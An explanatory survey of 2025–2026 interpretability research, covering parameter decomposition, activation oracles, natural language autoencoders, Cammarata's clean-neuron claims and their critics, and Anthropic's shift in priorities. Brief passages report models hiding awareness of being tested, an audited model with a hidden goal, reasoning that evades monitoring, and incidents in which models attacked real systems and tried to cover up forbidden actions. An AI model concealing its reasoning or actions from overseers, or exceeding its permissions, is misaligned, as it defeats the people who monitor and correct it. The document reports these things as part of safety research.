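Parameter decomposition takes an ordinary trained model and divides up its weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others introduced it in early 2025 as an alternative to dictionaries of features. In the version that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published that summer, each weight matrix is a sum of very simple matrices:

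$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each component reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The method assumes that the model needs only a few components for any input. A small extra network estimates the importance of component $c$ for input $x$ as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. A component with importance 0 can therefore be weakened by any amount without changing the output, while one with importance 1 must stay at full strength. A penalty pushes the importances down, so the method marks as few components as possible as important for each input.

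Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into components that must add up to the original weights, so it avoids a risk of transcoders, which imitate the model and may compute the answer in a different way. In 2025 the method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition. These are fair first tests, but sparse autoencoders also passed such tests before they had problems on real models. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects parameter decomposition to be one tool among several. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he suggested using it for attention and a different method for the residual stream.

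### Turning activations into text

Other researchers trained language models to describe activations in words. In December 2025 a group that included Anthropic researchers published *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that answers questions about activation vectors, which it receives in place of some of its input words. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the original model was given, whether a sentence has a certain property, or which words came just before or after the text that produced the activations.

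The oracles could answer questions quite unlike those in their training. If fine-tuning had taught a model a fact or a harmful tendency, an oracle could often identify it from the model's activations on text that never mentioned it, even though the oracle had not been trained on any such model. On four practical tests, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals.

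However, an oracle is a language model and will answer any question. If the activation doesn't contain the answer, the oracle can produce a plausible guess in the same confident tone, and a leading question may shape the guess. The oracle may also infer the answer from clues in the activation, in which case the answer is right but the original model never inferred it.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the error as small as possible:

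$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor. Sparse autoencoders have the same objective, but here a passage of text takes the place of the list of active features. Text consists of separate tokens, so no gradient can pass back through it to the verbalizer. The researchers used reinforcement learning instead, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation well.

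Natural language autoencoders' descriptions of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 became more informative during training. They included user traits inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers had needed to suspect such evaluation awareness before they could build a vector to remove it. Natural language autoencoders also helped automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and the auditors could succeed without its training data. In Marks and colleagues' earlier exercise, the successful human teams could search documents that stated the hidden goal.

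The training doesn't require descriptions to be true. For example, an activation might represent a chemistry question from a student, while the verbalizer writes that the student is anxious about tomorrow's exam. If the words "chemistry" and "student" are enough to rebuild most of the activation, the invented exam barely worsens the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, and they checked their audit findings with other techniques and altered prompts. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that nobody can trace a phrase back to the part of the activation that produced it. A monitor built this way could report a thought that the model never had. Its findings are therefore best treated as leads to check by other means, as they were in the work on Opus 4.6.

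### Cammarata and the return to neurons

Transcoders and natural language autoencoders both translate a network into something else because researchers had concluded that its neurons were unreadable. Nick Cammarata disputed that conclusion on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire. Cammarata, who had worked on the Circuits thread and on OpenAI's automated neuron explanations, argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition.

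The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Superposition was named after a circuit that seemed to spread a car signal over unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He attributes the confusing last layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture. With later design improvements and the same model size and training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

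His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic, but its training history shows how the meanings are related.

For Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate:

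| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2 to 4% |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one role when positive and an unrelated role when negative counts as two clean poles. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many of the weaker activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. Some apparent second roles were errors by the audit tool, which looked only at the words before each token. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated activations, but many of them came just before the word "boat".

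The 90 per cent is not comparable with the 1.7 per cent that his OpenAI project found interpretable in 2023, because both the model and the standard changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison on the same model, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. The standard and the tools still differ, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from better explanations and how much from a looser definition.

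*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), shows the method more clearly, on a different model. That model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some groups of neurons run on each token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in these groups, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. For the strong activations, they traced which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons it affected, then grouped the activations by role. Most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic.

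AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model given these descriptions was 95 per cent accurate at telling text that activates a neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test, since a vague description is enough to reject most random text. The researchers also had a model write new text from each description, and the neurons fired more strongly on it than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is better evidence, because a wrong description would be unlikely to produce such text.

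### Objections

People outside the field were the most enthusiastic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), collected reactions from OpenAI staff who called the essay a major moment in scientific history. One observer noted that interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought it was "fine". Nanda said that the essay was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture, and that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely. Several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also doubted that readable neurons would give a complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something harmful when combined with others.

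Scale is another problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an independent group applied the companion paper's sparsity test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction by a large model could therefore involve a very large number of neurons, even if every one is readable.

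Even if most MLP neurons have a meaning of their own, the residual stream would still have superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, so the stream would have to hold far more meaningful directions than it has dimensions. Cammarata's evidence weakens the claim that MLP neurons mix unrelated things, which was the original reason for suspecting superposition, but it doesn't rule out superposition in the residual stream.

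Two studies by Anthropic fellows in November support a moderate version of his view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its effect is the same in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

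*Part 2* then tested whether neurons are useful. Neurons chosen without any training detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also outperformed sparse autoencoders. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons are already part of the model, whereas a dictionary takes a great deal of compute to train.

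### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done more than any other to develop the ambitious approach, also changed course. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

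One reason was that reading what models write had become a less dependable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Activations are the obvious place to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic also needed to explain specific incidents in which its models and others had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The remaining aim is to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour in new situations.

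This looks close to the DeepMind team's position, but that team stressed the weak results of its own methods, whereas Lindsey put most weight on new problems that need the tools now. He also thought a complete account of a model's mechanisms would be hard to achieve, and found that turning activations into text was working better. Anthropic already uses such methods in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey did not think they were reliable enough yet to be a main line of defence.
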